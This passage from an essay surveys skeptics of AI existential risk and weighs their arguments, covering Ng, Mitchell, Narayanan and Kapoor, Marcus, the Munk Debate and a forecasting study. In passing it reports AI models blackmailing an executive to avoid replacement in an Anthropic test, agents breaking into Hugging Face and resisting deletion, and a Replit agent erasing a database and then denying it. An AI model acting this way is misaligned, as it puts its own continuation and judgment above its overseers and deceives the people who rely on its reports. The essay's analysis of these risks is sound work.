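Ng had accepted another danger that June. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model was a significant step forward in finding software vulnerabilities. He expects this to favour defenders eventually, since they can patch what they find, but he called the period before they catch up "a legitimate risk". He seems readiest to accept a danger once a system has demonstrated it. That is sensible for most technologies, but it would not help with a failure that people couldn't recover from.

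### Rules for uses or rules for models?

Ng told the senators that regulating large AI models makes as little sense as regulating powerful electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so governments regulate the devices and weapons. He wants them to regulate AI the same way, with rules for uses such as medicine, lending and self-driving cars that get stricter as a product reaches more people. He also asked for laws to make the largest platforms more transparent.

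This is a reasonable way to handle most harms, and Ng is right that a model's size is a crude measure of its danger. But an AI agent can act during testing, whereas a motor does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine. Ng's statement defines AI technology as a system that has not yet reached any user and may still be in testing in a company's data centre. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit that definition, since they ran on unreleased models. Rules that take effect when a company releases a product would have come too late to prevent the attack.

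Laws against hacking still apply, and they might be enough when courts can punish the offender and companies can repair the damage. Rules on models are most useful against irreversible harm, so the case for them depends partly on whether Ng is right to dismiss existential risk. Governments could also regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI, including how they test it. The interviewer Wiblin, who has discussed this with the policy analyst Dean Ball, notes that Ball opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later because new reasoning models had impressed him.

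Ng has shifted his position a little. His June letter called a White House executive order a "reasonable compromise", even though the order sets up a voluntary system for companies to share their most advanced models with the government. European law goes further. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act lists loss of control among the risks of general-purpose models, in the same paragraph as the cyber and weapons risks, and concludes that Europe has settled the argument. The Act settles what companies there must consider, but not whether the risk is real, since legislators can be wrong about that as easily as anyone else.

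### Publicity and the ladder

Ng told the Senate that some people who warn of extinction are sincere, but many have something to gain. Charities can raise money to fight "phantoms", and individuals can earn speaking fees. Large companies can use fear to get licensing or reporting rules that "pull up the ladder" and keep out new competitors and free open-source models.

Many others make the same charge. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of AI leaders who warn of doomsday that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Anthropic's warnings an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to its own advantage.

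Even if the charge were entirely true, the danger would be the same size. A fire-alarm salesman profits from fear of fire, but houses still burn down. Motives do affect how much a warning is worth as evidence. If an executive would predict catastrophe whether or not one was likely, outsiders learn almost nothing from the prediction and should ignore it, but they shouldn't treat it as proof of safety. Ng accepts the general principle, writing in an October 2024 letter in The Batch that people should argue about policies on their merits "rather than hypothetical motivations".

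The charge has some support as an account of what companies do. AI companies have asked for regulation, and in September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all backed a slowdown. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) think the three men's reasons may be self-serving, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Ng's concern for smaller competitors is also legitimate. Musk replied to him in 2023 that the risk comes from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, not from a startup in a garage (SiliconANGLE, 2023). But many startups build on free models that larger companies release, and would suffer if new rules ended those releases.

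Other companies have opposed new rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which put safety duties on developers of the largest models, and The Batch also welcomed the governor's veto. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang puts the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero and prefers existing laws to new ones. Defenders of the charge can reply that companies like regulation in general but fight any bill that would bind them. That may be true of some, but a theory that fits both support and opposition doesn't explain much. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* also observed in 2023 that challengers to the dominant companies were asking governments to intervene as well.

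The charge is weakest against employees. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026), although slower development could lose their employers business. Hinton and Coxon both gave up their jobs, and Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". People can still exaggerate for attention or because their friends agree with them. In his October 2024 letter, Ng describes how praise encourages people to become more alarmist, and how they then feel bound to stay consistent. That pressure could equally affect a skeptic such as Ng, who has given much the same answer since 2015.

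Ng thinks September's warnings were part of another publicity campaign. But Constantin writes that The Next Web's reporting found people imitating Coxon, with no sign of coordination. Coxon's post reached 150 million views, and within days tech workers were parodying it, replacing the line about extinction with absurd ones.

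## What do Melanie Mitchell and other skeptics outside the AI industry argue?

Unlike LeCun and Ng, who have both led AI research at large companies, Melanie Mitchell works at a nonprofit institute. Her main doubt is whether people can judge how intelligent AI is. She argued on LeCun's side in the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI is an existential threat, but she is much less confident than he is that engineers will make AI safe.

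### Four fallacies about intelligence

AI has disappointed its admirers before. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any work a person can do within twenty years. The field has since swung between booms and "winters", when funding dried up. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames the overconfidence on four mistaken assumptions:

- **Progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.** She repeats an engineer's joke that this is like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon.
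- **What people find easy is easy for machines.** Computers beat people at chess while they still struggled with a crowded pavement. Mitchell criticises Ng here, because he said in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second.
- **Human words describe what programs do.** Researchers say that a program "understands" or has a "goal", and name tests after the abilities they hope to measure. These "wishful mnemonics" can mislead the researchers themselves.
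- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Most AI research assumes that intelligence can exist without a body, emotions or a social life.

Some of Mitchell's evidence is out of date. In 2021 she listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and self-driving cars among the field's broken promises. Chatbots now converse fluently, as she acknowledges in her recent work, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. She may still be right that the reasoning she criticized is fallacious, but a technology can succeed after disappointing people for decades.

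The assumption about the brain matters most for existential risk. Mitchell challenges it in responding to Bostrom's paper clip machine and to Stuart Russell, who in 2019 imagined a superintelligent climate control system that lowers carbon dioxide by getting rid of people, as in Hinton's later example. To her, both stories seem to assume a machine that is superintelligent but lacks basic common sense. In people, intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and Mitchell concludes that it is "not at all clear" that these can be separated.

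However, the stories depend on fewer assumptions than she thinks. Russell's climate system could know that people want to live and still pursue its target, just as the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the break-in was unethical and carried on. Evidence about how the parts of the human mind fit together is also a weak guide to machines that developers build and train very differently.

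### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell's own later work makes that last problem worse for her. *Jagged Intelligence*, her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, describes how uneven AI's abilities are. Someone who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but AI systems can do brilliantly on one problem and fail at another that looks almost the same to a person.

Her example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the total, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A model that uses every number in the problem might subtract five and answer 185. All the models they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this.

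Newer models get the kiwi problem right, so it no longer shows a limit of the technology. The unevenness is harder to dismiss, and people who expect a lot from AI see it too. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

She also thinks that benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to advertise their models, are a poor guide to real ability. A model may have seen the questions during training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A score also doesn't show whether a model would still answer correctly if someone reworded the question, or whether it got the answer for a good reason. One neural network for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the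 photograph included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in pictures of malignant ones. Exams written for people are also unreliable because they are designed for candidates who haven't memorised much of the internet.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and memorisation cannot explain the best recent results. AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so their training data contained no proof to copy. Mitchell's point about jobs has lasted better. Benchmarks test separate tasks, while most jobs require people to see how tasks relate and to adapt when something changes. If she is right, AI will take longer to replace people than its benchmark scores suggest, so her argument, like LeCun's criticism of LLMs, is mainly about timing.

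Unreliability might make AI safer for now, because a system that makes bizarre mistakes would struggle to carry out a long, secret plan to take power. Scribner notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. But an unreliable system can still do damage, even without great intelligence, if it has the necessary access and makes a bad decision. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* describes a coding agent from the company Replit that erased a live database during a test project and then denied doing so.

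Jaggedness also makes danger harder to predict. A model that fails an easy puzzle may be excellent at breaking into computers, and seeing it fail would falsely reassure its operators. Jaggedness weakens Mitchell's 2021 argument too. She doubted that great intelligence could exist without common sense, but she now describes machines that do advanced mathematics and make mistakes no child would make. Such a machine resembles Bostrom's paper clip maker more than her earlier paper would suggest, although it isn't superintelligent and its lack of common sense might well defeat any plan it made.

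### An agent or a library?

Mitchell thinks the words people use for AI affect what they do about it. Many people see a chatbot as an individual with a mind. Some scholars would rather call it a cultural technology, like writing, the printing press or a library, which gives people access to what others have learned. She is sympathetic to this view and calls the name "artificial intelligence" the field's original sin. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had preferred "complex information processing".

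Mitchell argues that the way people think of AI has steered research. Scientists who think of an LLM as a person find it natural to give it an IQ or personality test, or to use it in place of human volunteers in psychology experiments. These views also affect the law. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, a defence that wouldn't work if AI were seen as a library. Regulators who see AI as a tool might treat it like a medical device or a car, while those who see a possible rogue agent are more likely to limit the computing power used in training, or to demand strong evidence that a model won't deceive people.

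In a 2025 review for the TLS, Mitchell considers the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield's "Duck Test", under which something that behaves like a thinking mind probably is one. She replies that people readily see minds in anything that talks fluently. In the 1960s, many users thought that Eliza, a chatbot that filled in simple templates, understood them deeply. Mitchell objects only to saying that today's LLMs think, and accepts that whether some future machine could think is a separate question.

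That is a fair answer to Summerfield, but the argument for loss of control doesn't depend on machines having minds. Engineers can observe whether a program copies itself to another server without deciding whether it wants to. An LLM with the right tools and permissions can do this and a library can't, so comparing the two can mislead. Calling a program an agent can also mislead, since the name doesn't give it a drive for power.

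Mitchell (2025) describes a test of AI models in *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎*, the Chinese translation of her Science column about why chatbots lie. Anthropic told the models to play "Alex", an AI that reads a fictional company's email and whose goal is to promote American industry. The emails revealed that the company planned to replace Alex with a system that had different goals, and that the chief executive was having an affair. In nearly all the tests, the models threatened the chief executive to prevent the replacement.

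Mitchell sees no need to explain this by fear or ambition. Models learn from huge amounts of human writing to play whatever character a prompt suggests, and an AI that attacks people to save itself is one of the most common plots in science fiction. Anthropic noted that it had packed a lot of important information closely together, which may have encouraged the models to use all of it. Mitchell traces flattery and invented answers to a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's replies and tend to prefer agreeable ones. In her example, ChatGPT praised a writer's essays and later said it couldn't open them. Many chatbots can now open links, but in 2026 she was still describing chatbots that confidently summarise books that don't exist.

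Her explanation may be correct, but an agent that is only continuing a story can still send a blackmail email. Role-play also explains some cases better than others. Mitchell wrote in 2025 that models had resisted shutdown only in tests, and warned that agents acting in the real world might reveal more misbehaviour. A year later, OpenAI's agents resisted deletion during their attack on Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to play an AI in danger.

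### What does Mitchell deny?

Mitchell denies that LLMs have shown humanlike understanding, that benchmark scores prove human-level ability, and that existing evidence supports the idea of a purely rational superintelligence. In the TLS review, she called scenarios in which AI destroys humanity "more speculative, science fiction-like" than harms such as scams, bias and misinformation, and described superintelligent AI as "still imaginary".

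A speculative danger isn't necessarily improbable. When little evidence bears on a question, a reasonable person might put the risk at 1% or 10%, or refuse to give a number. Mitchell gives no number in the 2021 paper, the column or the two later essays. Ng's figure of one in ten million requires confidence about future machines, whereas Mitchell's main complaint is that researchers barely understand current ones.

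Mitchell also doesn't think that AI is under control. In the Science column, she counts herself among the researchers who consider the risks from misbehaving models too serious to ignore, and she agrees with a paper arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. She wants people to supervise AI systems at all times, as do many people who fear extinction, but she expects commercial interests and American politics to make this difficult. The Yale Review chose the subtitle "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs" for her essay. According to her newsletter post *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*, she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence" as the title.

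### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Mitchell quotes on the weakness of benchmarks, go further than she does by offering a forecast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

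Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and their forecast relies on the difference between inventing something and using it. Researchers first invent a method, such as the LLM. Companies then turn it into products, people and businesses adopt those products, and organisations and laws change to make good use of them. There is a limit to how fast each stage can happen.

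In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades partly because AI has to learn to drive by driving, and nobody can let an unsafe car practise freely. He also reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures will have dated quickly, but they show that many people can try a technology without relying on it much.

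If change is slow, institutions have time to find problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. They reject "fast takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from failures. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, interprets their argument to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature because such laws would aim at the wrong targets.

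They also warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal, for example by worsening inequality. That is a real drawback, but waiting for evidence could be much worse if AI turns out not to be normal. Their essay describes what they see as the median outcome and gives no probability for worse ones. Precautions can be justified even when the median outcome is safe, which is why people buy fire insurance. Hinton also expects humanity to survive in the median case, yet he puts the risk at 10–20%.

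*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow where safety matters, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life. A more serious problem for them is that AI companies don't need to wait for others to adopt AI. If AI can do AI research, a single company can use it internally to improve its models while hospitals and factories are still deciding whether to buy an older version.

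This has started to happen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models improved in one year by as much as they would previously have in two, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI (reported in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). METR called this highly uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

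The doubling may understate AI's contribution. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI help speeds up the research work but doesn't by itself supply more chips or data. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first. If progress grew with the square root of research work, for instance, AI would have to make that work four times as fast to double the rate of progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

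Narayanan had answered part of this in September 2026, when Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI had automated. He argued on Substack that handing tasks to AI is far from automating a whole process, which is itself far from faster progress or an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an ever-increasing rate. His precedent is software development, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies still need engineers and release new features only moderately faster. He expects research to follow the same pattern, with people doing the work that is hard to write down as a task. He also suspects that researchers who all use similar models will end up with similar ideas.

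METR's estimate came two months later and counts against one part of this, since AI assistance does seem to have made Anthropic's models improve faster. Narayanan could reply that the improvement is on benchmarks, which he distrusts, and that people are still involved at many points. But he thinks human involvement keeps AI under control, and he accepts that "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, could end that involvement. He calls that process a more important and more practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. His optimism therefore depends on people remaining necessary to AI research, or on governments requiring their involvement.

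### Gary Marcus on extinction

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who backed Hinton's call for cooperation in 2023, thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction and has a very low opinion of AI companies. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he signed that year's letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the Statement on AI Risk two months later.

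Marcus returned to the subject after Jacob Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not survive the next five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus defends Coxon against personal attacks and thinks he is a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But Marcus doubts that those people know much about the world beyond their technical work, including how wars are fought.

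Marcus argues that even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over and couldn't be unplugged, somebody would still have to explain why every last person would die. He thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent, but he doesn't expect them to try to take over anytime soon. The best attempt he knows at such an explanation is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he finds its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing. In his July 2025 post *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he expects some people to survive because humans are genetically varied, live all over the planet and are very resourceful.

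Those are good reasons to think that a single plague or war would leave survivors. They are less reassuring about an opponent that could keep looking for survivors, or that changed the whole planet's environment for its own purposes. They also don't apply to permanent loss of control. Still, Marcus is right that a motive and great intelligence don't guarantee total success. A review in Lawfare calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven because they haven't settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The answer to each of those questions could also turn out to be bad.

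Marcus still worries about AI. In October 2026 he predicted that it would cost lives and said that self-regulation was insufficient (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). In his post about Coxon, he calls the leading companies hubristic and says that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may prove to be among the worst things humanity has done. He partly blames the people who warn of extinction, because he thinks each warning persuades investors to put in billions more. But investors were also responding to products that sell, and he doesn't show how much of the money the warnings brought in.

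Marcus has also changed his own estimate. In May 2025 he thought extinction "vanishingly unlikely". Two months later, after Elon Musk's company xAI failed to stop its chatbot Grok from praising Hitler, he raised his estimate to about 3%, which is 300,000 times Ng's. He had begun to imagine a reckless and very powerful person spreading badly controlled AI and robots around the world. The 3% estimate has no deadline, so it is compatible with his confidence about 2030.

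## Are the two camps answering the same question?

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question. When asked whether AI "poses an existential threat", one person may think of today's chatbots and another of machines that nobody has built yet. They may also disagree about whether a world run by AI, in which people lived comfortably, would be a catastrophe. But evidence from a public debate and a forecasting study, both from 2023, suggests that a large factual disagreement would remain even if the question were precise.

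### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto. The motion, "AI research and development poses an existential threat", specified no date or probability. The Hub (2023) published interviews that the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had recorded with all four beforehand.

Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. It might pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. A malicious person might order an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that keep people in charge might lose out to rivals that let AI decide, until people are neither in control nor needed. Bengio also worried about misuse and loss of control. He didn't know whether machines smarter than people were three or thirty years away, but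 thought work on the problem had to start either way.

LeCun made his usual comparison with jet engines, and added that if people couldn't make advanced AI safe, they wouldn't build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. Mitchell said that society's many layers of institutions and technology protect it against sudden shocks. She thought misuse was the only plausible route to catastrophe, but didn't believe AI would give malicious people a new and extremely powerful way to destroy humanity.

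Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. One account gives the result as 61% to 39%, but Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3% swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, which implies 64% to 36%. Many people could have switched in opposite directions and still produced that small net change. An audience vote measures persuasion, not who was right, and nobody knows how many people answered the email.

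Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's guardrail design, sided with Bengio and Tegmark but thought all four speakers often talked past each other. He listed five ways in which they did so:

- **Safety work.** LeCun denied there was a threat because people would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fires spreading through a city, which an outside observer may consider a minor problem because the fire department prevents it, while the fire chief thinks about it constantly.
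- **Timing and LLMs.** The speakers argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, Byrnes writes, people would still call it an existential threat.
- **Impressions.** Both sides chose arguments partly for the associations they would create in the audience's mind.
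- **Policy.** They kept turning to which laws would be good or bad. Byrnes himself considers the risk very large but was weakly opposed to a ban on large training runs that others had proposed.
- **Priorities.** Mitchell argued that even discussing existential risk distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. This could be true of a real risk and false of an imaginary one.

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later tested part of Mitchell's claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, and the headlines about catastrophic risks didn't change that. This is good evidence about how the public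 reacts to headlines, but weaker evidence about whether existential risk distracts governments and charities, which have limited money and staff.

Clearer wording would have changed some of the answers in Toronto. LeCun could have accepted that advanced AI would be dangerous if nobody made it safe, since he already regarded LLMs as unsafe. He and Bengio would still have disagreed about the factual questions of whether engineers will find a safe design and whether every developer will use it.

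Mitchell's disagreement with Bengio was mostly about timing. Byrnes understood her to mean that AI capable of threatening humanity won't arrive in the foreseeable future, though she gave no number of years. He replied that people plan more than thirty years ahead for climate change and retirement, and that nobody should be 99% sure what AI researchers won't achieve in thirty years. Byrnes reported that LeCun thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, which was about what Bengio and Tegmark thought. LeCun and Mitchell therefore opposed the motion for reasons that partly conflict. Mitchell's main reason for reassurance fails if LeCun is right about timing, though his safety design is less urgent if she is right.

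Tegmark's point about competition shows that "losing control" is also ambiguous. LeCun's guardrails are meant to keep a machine obedient, but people could lose control collectively even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. Griffiths put a similar scenario to Mitchell, who replied that AI would not be capable or autonomous enough in the near future to replace everything people do. That answer is also about timing, and it leaves open whether people could keep control of a more capable AI while competing with each other.

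### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The main question, much more precise than the Munk motion, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

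Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events over a year or two, rather than machine learning researchers like LeCun and Ng. The other two were subject specialists. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study, and by others in the EA community. Neither group represents the outsiders in the convergence claim. The organisers also chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The study is more useful for learning why people still disagree after a long discussion.

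The participants worked together for eight weeks in April and May. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks they held one-to-one video calls in which each person tried to summarise the other's position. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

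The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little even to this modest change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

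One of the other three had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". They could be just as worried about losing control and still give a lower number, because the study's definition excludes a takeover that leaves enough people alive and productive. Wording made a real difference in that case, but misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

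The researchers also asked about other outcomes and longer periods. The table's wider set of bad outcomes includes extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100, final estimate | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
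| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of them within the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

The concerned group's estimate of the chance of extinction or collapse by 2100 is about 170 times the skeptics', but its estimate for the wider set of outcomes is less than five times theirs. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates are close. The choice of outcomes and deadline therefore explains much of the ratio between the groups. But including the wider set of outcomes increases the gap before 2100 from about 20 percentage points to 27.

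People who give similar total risks may also fear different outcomes. The concerned group put the chance that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 at 12%, against the skeptics' 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in a way that caused a large fall in well-being. People who agree that things may go badly can still want different precautions if some expect widespread misery and others expect extinction.

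### What divided them?

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. The skeptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected some important tasks to still need people, and AI's physical abilities to develop more slowly than its reasoning. They also gave a 20% chance that such AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

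The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to early signs of danger. Rosenberg and colleagues found different starting points behind these disagreements. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread and large mammals died out on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

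The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that could happen by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar evaluator that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. On average, learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. A positive finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe tenfold, but only to 1%. In 2023, the median skeptic gave such a finding a 1% chance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did some of these things, but that was a break-in during a company's test, not an evaluator's finding that AI can do all three.

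Participants were most willing to follow people like themselves. The concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, while most skeptics wouldn't change their estimates. The skeptics would learn most if superforecasters changed their minds. Following peers may be reasonable, because a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. But it also means the members of each group are not fully independent.

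### Common ground in 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and progress then accelerates rapidly. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which both sides agree. Much of the agreement depends on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Even Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if companies built and deployed it within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all.

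The disagreement is therefore largely about whether strong AGI will come soon. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which limits the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

Both sides think that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and they think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. But Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on ways to control AI other than alignment, which *AI 2027* predicts will fail as AI becomes superhuman. Careful wording narrowed their dispute to one that evidence could help settle.

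Opponents can also share a mistaken forecast. Kapoor and colleagues all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's new mathematical proofs have already shown that forecast to be wrong.

### Four separate questions

Whether AI is an existential threat depends on at least three questions of fact: whether superintelligence will come soon, whether people can control it, and whether a failure would be permanent. Someone who expects an existential catastrophe soon must give the worrying answer to all three, while a skeptic needs only one reassuring answer. LeCun argues mostly that people can control superintelligence, and Mitchell that it will not come soon. Ng reaches his estimate by multiplying several low probabilities.

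Whether AI risk should be a priority now is a separate question, because it also depends on what is at stake and on the downsides of precautions. One of the skeptics in the forecasting study thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. *Big bang, low bar* similarly argues that a possible catastrophe deserves serious attention even when the evidence for it is limited. This argument is a good reason to study the danger, but it doesn't show that the benefits of a particular measure, such as a pause, outweigh its downsides.

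The table gives each person's most relevant answer, with its year. The 2023 answers from LeCun, Mitchell and Bengio come from The Hub's interviews, and Ng's come from his Senate statement. Several answers on timing are about human-level AI, while Hinton's is about when the danger might arrive. Mitchell's cell on control is blank because she has called for constant human supervision of AI but hasn't clearly said whether people could control a superintelligence.

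| Person | Will superintelligence come soon? | Can people control it? | Would failure be permanent? | Should this be a priority now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Human-level AI perhaps within a decade, but not from LLMs (2025) | Yes, with built-in objectives and guardrails, though the design is unsolved (2025) | No, people would stop if it went wrong (2023) | Safety is part of engineering, but development shouldn't slow down (2026) |
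| Ng | No, human-level AI is a long way off (2025) | Very probably; under 0.1% chance that a top system goes rogue and aims to wipe out humanity (2023) | Under 1% chance that a rogue system could kill everyone (2023) | No, there are "real problems to solve" (2026) |
| Mitchell | No, it is "still imaginary" (2025) | | Unlikely, because society is resilient (2023) | Present harms and misbehaving models matter more than extinction (2025) |
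| Hinton | The danger may arrive within ten years (2026) | Doubtful; a much smarter system would often take control to get things done (2026) | It could be, since AI might kill everyone (2026) | Yes, Congress may have only a year to act (2026) |
| Bengio | Perhaps in a few years, perhaps in decades (2023) | Uncertain, but research and regulation can reduce the risk (2023) | It could be, with the destruction of humanity as "one extreme" (2026) | Yes, whether it is three or thirty years away (2023) |

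## How many machine learning researchers share the skeptics' view?

LeCun, Ng and Mitchell might speak for most of their field or only a small part of it, and so might Hinton and Bengio. Surveys of ordinary researchers are a better guide than the views of famous ones, but the two largest surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, the typical researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. In the other, only about 3% mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI.

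### A typical estimate of 5%

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants. In all, 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted.

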